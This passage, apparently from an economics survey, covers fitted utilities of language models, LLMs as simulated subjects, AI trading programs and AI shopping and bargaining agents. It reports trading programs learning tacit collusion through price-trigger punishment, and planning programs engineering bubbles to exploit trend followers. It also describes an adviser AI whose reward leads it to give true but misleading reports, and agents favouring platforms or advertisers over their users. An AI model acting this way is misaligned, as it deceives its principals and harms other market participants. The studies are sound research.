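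They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these frequencies. In their method, the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), and the model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a goldfish 84% of the time and a goldfish over a cactus 84% of the time. If all three utilities vary by the same amount, the parrot is two steps above the cactus, and the model should choose it 98% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, these utilities don't fit. A computer searches for the averages and variances that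 come closest to all the recorded choices, and the researchers check them against choices that they left out of the search.

The fit improved as models got larger, and circular rankings fell below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues also offered gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Expected utility theory requires the utility of a gamble to equal the average utility of its possible results, and larger models came closer to this. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

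The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

### "No preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives using two answer scales. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving lives in one country and in another, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with "No preference" as the middle option, it chose that option for every pair.

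The rest of the study tested whether five leading models express the same values when the questions change slightly. The models answered an international opinion survey with the answer options in ascending or descending order, and with numbers or full text. These changes often moved their answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The models also compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for instance by stressing the individual or the group. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

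The two studies mostly measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to one type of question are consistent with each other, while Khan and colleagues tested whether its answers stay the same when the type of question changes. A model can be consistent in the first way but not the second, just as GPT-3.5 was consistent until the researchers reworded the prices.

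The two papers disagree about what GPT-4o's choices about human lives mean. Mazeika and colleagues infer a deeply ingrained bias, while Khan and colleagues infer an artefact of the forced choice. Neither reading fits all the evidence. GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to choose, which an indifferent model should not have done. But it dropped that ranking in every pair as soon as it could, so the ranking does not look firm either. Perhaps training taught GPT-4o to call all lives equal without removing a weaker tendency that decides forced choices. Which result matters more depends on the use. For a shopping agent that has to choose one television, the forced-choice result is more relevant.

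### Better versions of the same thing

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues had found extend to new cases. If a model prefers a decent generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent one to that outcome. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with the same 30 other outcomes.

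When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared the seven versions with another outcome, their choices passed a consistency test in only 59.5% of cases on average. To pass, a model had to choose each better version at least as often as any worse one. This is a strict test, since one small dip counts as a failure, and models usually did choose versions more often as quality rose. However, a model also passes if quality makes no difference to its choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 80% with reasoning, but quality affected its choices unusually little.

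Larger models were not reliably more consistent, contrary to the pattern Mazeika and colleagues found. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54%. Reasoning raised these scores to 59% and 74%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

Preferences normally affect what people will work for as well as what they choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, telling each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. Other models judged the work without knowing what was at stake. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high won 51% of comparisons with work for one it ranked low, which is no better than chance. Work done after a plain appeal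 for effort won 77%, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

The models responded somewhat to the stakes, writing worse when the prize would fund something harmful. But a utility function that predicts a model's choices almost perfectly may not help predict how hard the model will work for the things it chooses. Economists who write contracts for human agents rely on that link between choice and effort.

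### Simulated people

In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed using language models as simulated human subjects, which he called "Homo silicus". A researcher can give a model a budget, some information and a personality, then observe what it chooses, at a tiny fraction of the cost of recruiting people. Horton reran classic experiments, including one on whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and got results broadly similar to the originals. Market researchers have since used models to estimate how much customers would pay for a product.

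Language models share some human biases. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounts future money as people tend to, steeply for the first delay and more gently for later ones. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 today over $110 next month, yet prefer $110 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve. Models also avoid gambles with unknown odds, according to Andrews, and all twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were averse to risk.

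A simulated subject should make the same mistakes as people, and as often, so GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores in the standard budget tasks are a weakness. Its 100 sets of decisions also varied much less than those of 100 different people would. Its consistency and preferences didn't change when Chen and colleagues told it to act as a child, an elderly person, or someone with more or less education, although both vary with age and education among people. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer opinion questions as people from 15 countries would. The models' answers differed from people's about six times as much as answers differed between countries, and still about twice as much after the researchers used software to improve the prompts.

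A language model that imitates an impatient shopper well has predicted what such a shopper would do, and it can then imitate a patient one without being inconsistent. In economics, having preferences means ranking options the same way from one choice to the next, so Andrews recommends testing a model's consistency within a single role.

The experiments don't always separate a model's own tendencies from its imitation of a sensible human. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was "a human decision maker" and asked for the solutions it liked most, so its answers may reflect either. Hadfield and Koh note that the text used to train language models includes economics textbooks as well as accounts of how people really behave. A model could therefore imitate either the textbook consumer or the biased one, depending on which kind of text the question resembles.

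### What a pass leaves open

A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods passes Afriat's test, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. It can do this without any information about what the goods are for. A shopping program that always maximised its developer's commission would also pass. Many utility functions usually fit the same purchases, and passing the test does not show that any of them is the customer's.

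Language models can differ widely in their attitude to risk even when nobody has tried to bias them. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, Qwen 3 (8B) would choose the second and the more cautious Ministral 3 (8B) the first. Both models rank investments consistently, so a client who let a model choose would get a different portfolio depending on the vendor. Buchanan and Foster also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 (8B), towards each of two attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched the target each time. Whoever trains a model can therefore set the preferences it consistently follows, in the customer's interest or in someone else's.

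Afriat's theorem also covers only the purchases in the data. GPT-3.5 passed 25 budget tasks with two goods but did worse when the researchers changed how they wrote the prices. Andrews suggests generating large numbers of choice problems, describing each in several ways, and counting it as a failure if the model's choices contradict each other across descriptions. A second model could search for the problems most likely to cause contradictions. This would be impractical with human subjects, who get tired, but it is easy with a program. The tests would show how far a model's consistency extends, but finding out whether its choices match what the customer wants would still require asking the customer.

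## What changes in financial markets when traders use machine learning?

Most investors want the highest return they can get for a given risk, and the hard part is forecasting which shares will provide it. Machine learning helps because it can weigh thousands of possible signs of future returns at once, from a firm's accounts to its past share prices. But while investors are still learning how much each sign matters, prices contain errors that look obvious later. Some programs also learn how to trade on a forecast, and they may learn to compete less.

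### Patterns that nobody could have used

In an efficient market, prices reflect the available information, so nobody can use it to earn more than a fair reward for risk. Economists usually test for efficiency by checking in past data whether some characteristic of firms, such as their recent share returns, predicted their later returns. They have found so many predictive characteristics that they call them a "factor zoo". The usual explanations are that the shares with higher returns were riskier or that investors were biased.

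Martin and Nagel (2020), in *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data*, offer another explanation, which is that investors were still learning. Their model has *N* shares and *J* characteristics, and a firm's dividend grows by

*x*₁*g*₁ + *x*₂*g*₂ + … + *e*

where each *x* is one of the firm's characteristics, each *g* is the weight of that characteristic, and *e* is chance. The weights are the same for all firms. Investors care only about average returns and the interest rate is zero, so a share's price equals the dividend they expect. One period lasts about a decade.

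Standard tests of market efficiency assume rational expectations, under which investors know the weight on every characteristic. Returns would then differ from what investors expected only by chance, and a researcher who compared returns with characteristics would find no relationship between them. This assumption is strong when investors would have to know hundreds of weights.

Martin and Nagel's investors instead estimate the weights from past dividends. They correctly believe from the start that most weights are small, so they move each estimate towards zero, a method called ridge regression. Suppose the true weight of a characteristic is 0.050 and the estimate from past data alone is 0.045. With 1,000 shares, 500 uncorrelated characteristics and four decades of data, the best estimate might be 0.040. Shares in firms that score high on this characteristic will then be slightly too cheap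 and will do better than investors expected. For other characteristics, the estimate will be too high.

A researcher looking back at the fifth decade can see these errors in the returns. Investors couldn't have profited from them at the time because they didn't know which of their estimates were too low. Knowing about the errors doesn't help anyone profit in the sixth decade either, because by then investors have used the same data to update their prices.

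If there are few characteristics compared with the number of shares, investors learn the weights well and their errors hardly affect returns. With more characteristics, a test can combine more of these small errors, which makes them easier to detect. The model's formulas give the following results for 1,000 shares and four decades of data, assuming the characteristics are uncorrelated and would explain half the variation in dividend growth if the weights were known.

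| Characteristics | Share of the variation in returns due to investors' errors | Chance that a standard test finds returns predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 48% |
| 500 | 10% | 94% |

If investors knew the weights, the chance in the last column would be 5% in every row. With 500 characteristics, the test almost always rejects market efficiency, even though investors make the best possible use of their information.

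A test on data from a different period is still meaningful. In Martin and Nagel's model, a trading strategy based on one decade's returns earns nothing on average in any later decade. More surprisingly, it also earns nothing on average in earlier decades, though they caution that this result may depend on their assumptions. Machine learning researchers routinely test a program on data they did not use to train it, mainly to check that it has not just memorised chance patterns. Here the practice also separates what investors could have known from what became visible only later.

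Martin and Nagel compared the two kinds of test on American shares, using 238 predictors based on each share's own returns over the previous ten years. Investors could in principle have calculated all of these predictors decades ago. A portfolio built on them earned only 36% as much in later data as in the 20 years of data used to build it. Investors' learning could explain much of that drop, but if they had learned ideally, the portfolio would have earned no average profit in the later data. The remaining profit might be a reward for risk or a sign of bias. It could also arise if investors ignored some predictors because they were costly to follow, and so moved their estimates too far towards zero.

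### Two funds with the same secret

A good forecast is worth less if a rival has it too. Suppose a share that usually pays $10 will pay $16 today, and only two funds know it. The price starts at $10 and rises by $1 for every thousand shares that traders order. In the Nash equilibrium, each fund orders 2,000 shares, the price reaches $14 and each earns $4,000. If each ordered 1,500, the price would reach only $13 and each would earn $4,500. But if one fund ordered 2,250 while the other stayed at 1,500, the first would earn about $5,060 and the second $3,375.

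The funds face the same temptation as two shops that both charge a high price. Their restraint also limits what other people can learn from the market, because the price moves only halfway from $10 to $16 when the funds hold back, compared with two thirds of the way when they compete.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied whether learning programs would hold back in this way. It adapted a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period, informed speculators learn the value *v* of a new asset, such as an option about to expire, and choose how much to order. Noise traders buy or sell at random, perhaps because they need cash. A market maker sees only the total order *y*, sets the price and takes the other side of any trade left over.

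The fourth group ignores news. These investors, who might be pension funds or people trading on chart patterns, buy when the price *p* is below the asset's usual value *v̄* and sell when it is above. Their demand is −*ξ*(*p* − *v̄*), so *ξ* measures how strongly they respond. If *ξ* is large, they absorb most orders and the price is close to *v̄* + *y*/*ξ*. If *ξ* is close to zero, the market maker focuses on inferring what the speculators know, and the price is close to the expected value of *v* given *y*.

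The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs like those in the pricing experiments. Each program's inputs were the current value and the last period's price and value, but not its rival's orders. It chose among 15 order sizes. Most experiments had two programs and 1,000 runs, and a run ended when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

### Punishment triggered by a price

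When noise traders were unimportant and *ξ* was large, the programs reached a collusion index of about 0.75, where 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would have raised profits by only about 12.5%.

The programs could detect a rival's large order only through the price. To see how they reacted, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that pushed the price in the same direction as the programs' own trades. A noise order of 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on their later trades. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led both programs to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and less aggressively in the one after. The programs thus punished each other for a price change that the noise order had caused. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy,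 because any price beyond some threshold sets off the punishment.

When Dou and colleagues stopped the programs from observing the last price, the index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that punishment explained the extra profit in these conditions.

The programs learned the strategy in stages. At first, both chose at random, and large orders paid well. As random choices became rarer, both kept placing large orders. These now paid badly because the rival was placing them too, so the programs' estimates of what large orders would earn fell. After periods of moderate price movement, small orders then began to have the higher estimate. When both programs placed small orders, the price again moved moderately, so the pattern sustained itself. After a large price movement, large orders still had the higher estimate for both programs.

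Noise undermines this arrangement because speculators can no longer tell from the price whether a rival has held back. The researchers prove that even fully rational speculators cannot sustain this kind of punishment when noise trading is heavy. They also can't sustain it when *ξ* is small, because they must then trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and noise again dominates the price.

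### Bad luck that lasts

Profits were also high when noise trading was heavy, but for a different reason. Suppose both funds order 2,000 shares and noise traders buy 5,000. The price reaches $19, and each fund loses $6,000. If noise traders sell 5,000 instead, the price is $9 and each fund gains $14,000. Each fund's average profit is still $4,000, but a program learns from these results one at a time.

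After a large loss, the program lowers its estimate of the profit from that order size and seldom tries that size again, so the estimate stays too low. After a large gain, it raises the estimate and repeats the order, and later results bring the estimate back down. Luck affects large orders more than small ones, so the programs tend to stop placing large orders too soon. Both programs earn more when both stop. The pricing programs that never retried a price cut made a similar error, but because of a rival's earlier low price rather than random trading.

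The researchers tested this explanation by forcing one program to place a larger order for one period. The program gained and its rival lost, but the rival did not respond. Changes in the market also affect the two causes of restraint differently.

| | Punishment | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise and large *ξ* | Heavy noise, or small *ξ* |
| Effect of more noise on the collusion index | Falls | Rises |
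| Effect of more patient programs | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Effect of more speculators | Falls, from four upwards | Falls |

With a large *ξ*, the collusion index is therefore high when there is very little noise or a lot of it, and lower in between. Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion, the first through "artificial intelligence" and the second through "artificial stupidity". Only the first is tacit collusion in the sense of high profits that depend on a threat, but both make the market less liquid, make prices less informative and keep them further from the asset's value.

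With little noise and a large *ξ*, each speculator earned about 54 units per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. With heavy noise, the speculators earned the same, but these investors lost 88 and noise traders lost the other 20. Most of these losses would have occurred without collusion, because informed traders profit from uninformed ones even when they compete.

Dou and colleagues warn that rules limiting a program's memory or complexity could prevent punishment but make biased learning worse. In their low-noise market, however, removing the past price eliminated the extra profit. The warning therefore applies mainly to noisy markets, where a regulator might do better to examine how a program corrects its estimates after bad luck.

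### Programs that plan a bubble

The Q-learning programs in these experiments react to past results. In later work, the same researchers used programs with a planning module, which predicts how current orders will affect later opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the results, as does Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

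Some investors in this market buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. Arbitrageurs would normally trade against a mistaken price, but here they have limited means to do so. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $10 to $12. Two funds each buy 1,000 shares at an average of $11.50 as the price climbs past $12. Trend followers also buy and push the price to $15. The funds then sell at an average of $13.50 and make $2,000 each, while the last trend followers hold shares that cost them nearly $15 and are worth $12.

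Such a plan is harder to sustain than simple restraint. Once the price is far above the share's value, each fund wants to sell before the other does. And if one fund abandons the plan before a large bubble has formed, the other can do little to punish it. In the simulations, the planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price triggers. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then profited from the reversal. They could also drive a price too low and profit when it recovered.

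The two projects point to opposite problems, with prices moving too little in response to news when programs hold back and moving too much when programs exploit trend followers. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) considers the second problem more worrying for regulators because it threatens stability as well as competition. That problem depends on a supply of trend followers who keep losing money. If they learned from their losses or ran out of capital, exploiting them would become less profitable.

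Bubbles may have causes other than planning by equally informed speculators. In a simulation from the spring conference programme of the investment journal JOIM (2025), some AI traders know more than others. The better-informed traders distort what the others learn, and the price temporarily moves away from the asset's value.

### Language models in the laboratory

Language models can trade without millions of rounds of practice, so researchers can test them in the kinds of laboratory markets that economists designed for people. Early results vary from market to market.

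*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market with a market maker, noise traders who trade at random, and language-model traders that all use one model family, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced noise traders. The models recognised gaps between price and value and traded to close them. This is a low standard, though, because any trader who buys below the true value and sells above it should improve on random trading. The experiment also provided a true value, which investors in Martin and Nagel's model have to estimate.

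Language models did less well when they had to discover a price together. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) uses language models to recreate the double auctions with human traders that the economist Vernon Smith described in a 1962 paper. In these auctions, the competitive price has to emerge from the traders' own bids and offers. Prices approached the competitive price less reliably when the traders were language models than when they were people. Behaviour varied between models, and between buyers and sellers. An earlier replication by Jia and Yuan also found that language models did not converge to the competitive price.

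These results show that a well-designed market is not enough to make capable programs find the competitive price. They are consistent with Gode and Sunder's finding that random traders captured nearly all the possible gains from trade in a double auction, because a market can be efficient even if the price never settles.

In a third experiment, *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), language models traded an asset in repeated auctions and made some mistakes common among people. They tended to sell assets that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, which economists call the disposition effect. They also gave recent price changes too much weight when forecasting the next ones. The market as a whole behaved much like earlier laboratory markets with human traders. Trading was heavier when the models disagreed, and an excess of buy orders predicted higher prices.

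Ouyang and Sui scored the models' written reasoning for twenty possible mechanisms, then changed the prompts to strengthen or weaken particular ones, which significantly changed the size of bubbles. A firm could make its trading agent less prone to bubbles by changing its instructions, but a popular prompt that encouraged trend following could make agents in many accounts more prone to them at once. Language models that extrapolate recent prices are also the kind of trader that planning programs learn to exploit.

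### From simulated markets to real ones

According to Dou and colleagues, leading hedge funds increasingly use AI to trade, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. There is much less evidence about how such programs affect each other. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) noted that there was no evidence yet of AI collusion in financial markets. Three years later, Goldstein wrote that researchers still had no data on which traders used which algorithms.

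Goldstein nevertheless considers the simulations credible. People may behave differently in a laboratory than at work, but being in an experiment doesn't change how a trading algorithm behaves. This answers one objection well, but the simulated market may still be unlike the real one, and the results depend heavily on the market. In the collusion study, changing the amount of noise was enough to switch the cause of collusion from punishment to biased learning, and nobody has measured where real markets lie on that scale of noise.

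Training is another difficulty, because the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At a thousand trades a second, 50 billion periods would take about 19 months of nonstop trading. Firms can train programs in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds do, but they can't include a rival's secret program in the simulation. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained pricing programs with new partners, most of the extra profit disappeared until the programs had learned again. Two funds that trained their programs separately might face the same problem, and the market might change before the programs could adapt. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and want future work to use more advanced learning methods and markets estimated from data.

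The simulations also leave out the main benefit of machine learning for investors, which is better forecasts. The speculators already know the asset's exact value, so the programs can only affect how much of that knowledge prices reflect. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites evidence that machine learning makes share prices more informative by extracting more from the available data. It also cites the concern that similar strategies could make markets fragile. If better forecasts add more information to prices than restrained trading keeps out, prices could become more accurate even while traders collude.

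Dou and colleagues cite some field evidence about who loses to AI traders. In a 2024 study by Shuaiyu Chen, Lin Peng and Dexin Zhou, AI-driven strategies profited mainly from the sentiment of small investors who trade on chart patterns. This matches the simulations with a large *ξ*, but it is not evidence of collusion, because competing programs would profit from the same investors. In slides for the same forum, Goldstein (2026) reports that early theoretical work suggests human traders with other sources of information may keep an advantage over AI in many cases.

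Economists have found signs of collusion in market data before. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Because the quotes were public, they could see this pattern without knowing what the dealers had said to each other. Restrained trading on private information is harder to detect, because a small order looks the same whether a fund is holding back or has little information.

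## What happens when people send AI agents to buy and bargain for them?

A fund can judge a trading program by its returns, and a shop can judge a pricing program by its profit. But someone who sends an agent to buy a television wants a good picture, a fair price and a screen that fits between two bookshelves, and may forget to mention the bookshelves. The principal, in economics, is the person or firm an agent acts for. An agent may misunderstand what its principal wants, or understand it and serve someone else instead. Its choices can also affect the prices other people pay.

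### An adviser with its own payoff

An example from Immorlica and colleagues shows that an AI can give accurate but worthless advice when its payoff depends on the conversation and not on what the shopper does next. A shopper can buy product A, which is worth 0 to them, or product B, which is worth 2 if both its features are good and −1 otherwise. Each feature is independently good half the time. Without advice, B is worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25 on average, so the shopper buys A.

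The AI knows both features but can report only one, and it must tell the truth. It is rewarded for how much its report improves the shopper's prospects as they appear at that moment. Reporting a good feature seems to raise the value of B to 0.5, because the other feature is good half the time. Reporting a bad feature changes nothing, because the shopper buys A anyway. The AI therefore reports a good feature whenever there is one, which happens in three of the four equally likely cases. B is worth buying in only one of those three, so B's average value after a good report is ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0, the same as A. If the AI had always reported the first feature, good or bad, its advice would have been worth 0.25 on average.

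People may also have reason to mislead their agents. Suppose a developer has trained a writing assistant to avoid jokes unless the user clearly wants them. Someone who slightly prefers a funny email to a formal one may do best to claim a strong preference. In another of Immorlica and colleagues' examples, exaggerating backfires because the assistant can write an email that is both formal and funny, but does so only for users who claim a moderate preference.

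### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Hadfield and Koh argue that whether agents' mistakes distort prices depends partly on how those mistakes are related. Suppose 10,000 shoppers value a television at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, and shops have 5,000 televisions to sell. If people shop for themselves, the price settles at $500, because 5,000 of them value a television at more than that.

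Now each shopper sends an agent. Half the agents, chosen at random, overestimate how much their shopper values a television by $100, and the other half underestimate it by $100. At a price of $500, the first half buy for every shopper who values a television at more than $400, and make 3,000 purchases. The second half buy for every shopper who values one at more than $600, and make 2,000. The total is still 5,000, so the price stays at $500. But 500 televisions go to people who value them at less than $500, while 500 people who value them at more than $500 go without.

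If every agent overestimates by $100, the price rises to $600. The televisions now go to the right people, but those people pay $500,000 more in total, and 1,000 of them pay more than the television is worth to them. Manufacturers also make too many televisions, because they see them selling for $600 although nobody without one values it at more than $500. A single large buyer could also push the price to $600, for example if a hotel chain's agent ordered 1,000 televisions by mistake.

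Independent errors cancel exactly in this example because the shoppers' values are evenly spread. If a large group valued a television at just under $500, random errors would create more purchases than they prevented, and the price would rise. Errors that average zero leave the price unchanged only if their effects on purchases also cancel out.

Many shoppers using the same agent are likely to share its errors, and Muse alone placed over half of the agent orders in Forter's data for late November 2026. Errors were common in Visa's test, but the test doesn't show whether they tend to be in the same direction. Any effect on prices must still be small while AI assistants account for so little of retailers' traffic.

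### Mistakes that help buyers

A shared error can also make buyers better off. Suppose a single seller has a product that costs nothing to make, and shoppers value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. The seller's most profitable price is $50. Half the shoppers buy, and they gain $25 each on average, or $12.50 per shopper when those who don't buy are included.

Now suppose every shopper uses an agent that never estimates the shopper's value for the product at more than $30. The seller would sell nothing at a higher price, so it charges $30. Seventy percent of shoppers buy and gain $35 each on average, which works out to $24.50 per shopper when non-buyers are included. The agents badly underestimate how much the keenest buyers value the product, but those buyers still get it and pay $20 less.

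Hadfield and Koh cite a similar result from Dai and Koh's *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (2024), which studies advertisements that change what people are willing to pay. On a scale where the seller would normally charge 0.50, the advertising plan that is best for consumers lowers the price to about 0.27. Consumers end up better off even though the plan distorts their choices. The plan that is best for the seller raises the price to about 0.82. Hadfield and Koh also mention a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI biases its recommendations to bring a monopolist's price down.

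Such errors help only if most buyers' agents make them. If one shopper's agent refused to pay more than $30 while the price stayed at $50, that shopper would go without.

### Cheaper search

Agents could also lower prices without making mistakes, by comparing more sellers. Suppose shops' prices for a television range evenly from $400 to $600, and getting each quote takes a person $15 worth of time. The lowest of *n* quotes is 400 + 200 / (*n* + 1) dollars on average, which is $450 for three quotes and $440 for four. The fourth quote would save $10 but take $15 worth of time, so the person stops at three. An agent that spends 10 cents on computing per quote would collect 44 of them and pay about $404. The agent saves the person about $86, counting the cost of searching.

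In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect large gains of this sort. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets has costs, such as finding prices and negotiating terms. Agents could do much of this work for very little. They could also negotiate for longer than people can bear to, and with many sellers at once. One example in the paper is an agent that starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

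They expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets where people already pay human agents, such as housing and recruitment. Even there, some tasks suit an AI agent better than others. It can represent a home seller more easily than a buyer, because the seller mainly has to weigh the price against a quick sale, while the buyer may care about schools, daylight, the commute and dozens of other things.

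People may sensibly accept worse decisions in return for less effort. In another example from Immorlica and colleagues, a correct choice is worth 5 and a wrong one −10. Thinking carefully takes effort worth 4 and always gives the right answer, for a net payoff of 1. Consulting an AI takes effort worth 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, for an average net payoff of 2.5. The person is better off with the AI but makes the wrong choice one time in ten. David Rothschild, a critic of Shahidi and colleagues, argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that researchers often compare agents with an ideal shopper who knows everything, when they should compare them with what the person would have done alone.

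The $86 saving also depends on sellers keeping their prices the same. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it didn't. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents may even increase these differences. An agent that finds the product a buyer likes best weakens competition from the alternatives. Sellers may also respond to easier comparison shopping by making their prices harder to compare.

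A signal may also lose its value when it becomes easier for everyone to send. Immorlica and colleagues consider a professor who wants an employer to hire both strong and typical students, while the employer wants only the strong ones. Writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4. In equilibrium, the professor writes one for every strong student and half the typical ones, and the employer hires two thirds of the students who have one. If an AI assistant reduces the loss from writing a letter to 1, the employer hires only one in six students with strong letters, because a higher rate would make it worthwhile for the professor to write them for every typical student. The professor's average payoff falls from 1.33 to 0.33, and the employer gains nothing. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem in job markets, where customised applications that take little effort can overwhelm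 employers.

### Coupons, subscriptions and better mousetraps

Cowen (2026), in *The economics of agents*, published in October, presents several conjectures by Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, about how personal agents will change markets. The most hopeful is that agents will reward product quality. If every shopper in effect spent ten hours researching each purchase, firms would gain more from improving their products and less from getting them in front of people. Information about quality would also become more valuable.

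Collison also expects some price discrimination to stop working. Suppose a shop charges $10, or $7 with a coupon that only patient shoppers look for. If every agent finds the coupon, the shop may withdraw it and charge everyone $8. Hurried shoppers would then pay $2 less, and coupon users would pay $1 more. Subscriptions pose a similar problem, because customers who forget to cancel help pay for those who remember. Collison is unsure who would gain or lose overall. He also doesn't predict whether agents will settle on the same few products or find different ones for people with different tastes.

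These are conjectures, and Collison offers no data for them. The conjecture about quality requires agents to recognise quality, which many of the agents in Visa's test failed to do. Cowen adds that sellers' agents may collude, which would make some prices rise for a while and then fall suddenly. Much of the argument also depends on personal agents acting in the consumer's interest, as Collison acknowledges.

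### Whose agent is it?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which a shopper takes from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides. A platform's agent is easy to use and has access to data that other agents lack. But it may steer shoppers towards whatever earns the platform most, and it won't mention that a rival sells the same thing for less. A shopper's own agent can compare platforms if they give it access.

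Many firms already try to keep AI agents off their websites. Rothschild doubts that agents can keep clicking through sites designed for people, because this threatens the business model of the firms that run them. He expects consumers' assistants to deal directly with businesses' service agents instead. Platforms could still prevent this by restricting which agents can communicate with each other, and would then keep a larger share of the gains. Researchers can use Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market, to study closed platforms, open markets, and markets in which only one side has agents.

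People who use an AI agent may not control it, because few will build their own. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also serve. Shahidi and colleagues think providers may offer free agents funded by advertising. Such an agent could help its user at every online shop and still favour the shops that advertise with its provider.

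### Why send a tougher agent?

In bargaining, a principal may do better with an agent whose goals differ from its own. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to concede. A car buyer who could pay $22,000 might send an agent that cannot go above $19,000. If the seller believes the limit is real and would accept as little as $18,000, the buyer may get the car for $19,000. This fails if the seller doubts the limit or expects the buyer to raise it later.

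The seller can do the same. The buyer would pay up to $4,000 more than the least the seller would accept, so they have $4,000 to share. Suppose each tells their agent to insist on a gain of either $1,000 or $3,000, and the agents split whatever is left after both demands.

| | Seller's agent insists on $1,000 | Seller's agent insists on $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent insists on $1,000 | $2,000 each | Buyer $1,000, seller $3,000 |
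| Buyer's agent insists on $3,000 | Buyer $3,000, seller $1,000 | No deal |

Each principal does best by choosing the type of agent, tough or moderate, that the other did not choose. When neither knows what the other will choose, there is a Nash equilibrium in which each picks the tough agent half the time. A quarter of the negotiations then fail, and each principal gains $1,500 on average, compared with $2,000 if both had sent moderate agents.

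People could always hire a stubborn lawyer to bargain for them, but they had to choose among the lawyers available. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can, in theory, give an AI agent any preferences they like, which could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) also models the design of agents as a game whose equilibria can harm everyone, and proposes mediators to improve the outcome.

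Patience is another form of toughness. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, two parties take turns to make offers, and every round of delay multiplies a party's gain by its discount factor. The party that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂)

where *δ*₁ is its own discount factor and *δ*₂ is the other party's. If both are 0.9, the share is 53%. If the first party's agent bargains as though *δ*₁ were 0.99, and the other side takes this patience to be real, the share rises to 92%. If both agents do so, it returns to about 50%.

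A prompt can easily make an AI agent more or less patient than the principal it bargains for. Liang and Xu (2026) studied this in supply-chain bargaining in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They found that the patience written into the prompt had the strongest influence on who got what, accounting for 90% of the explained variation.

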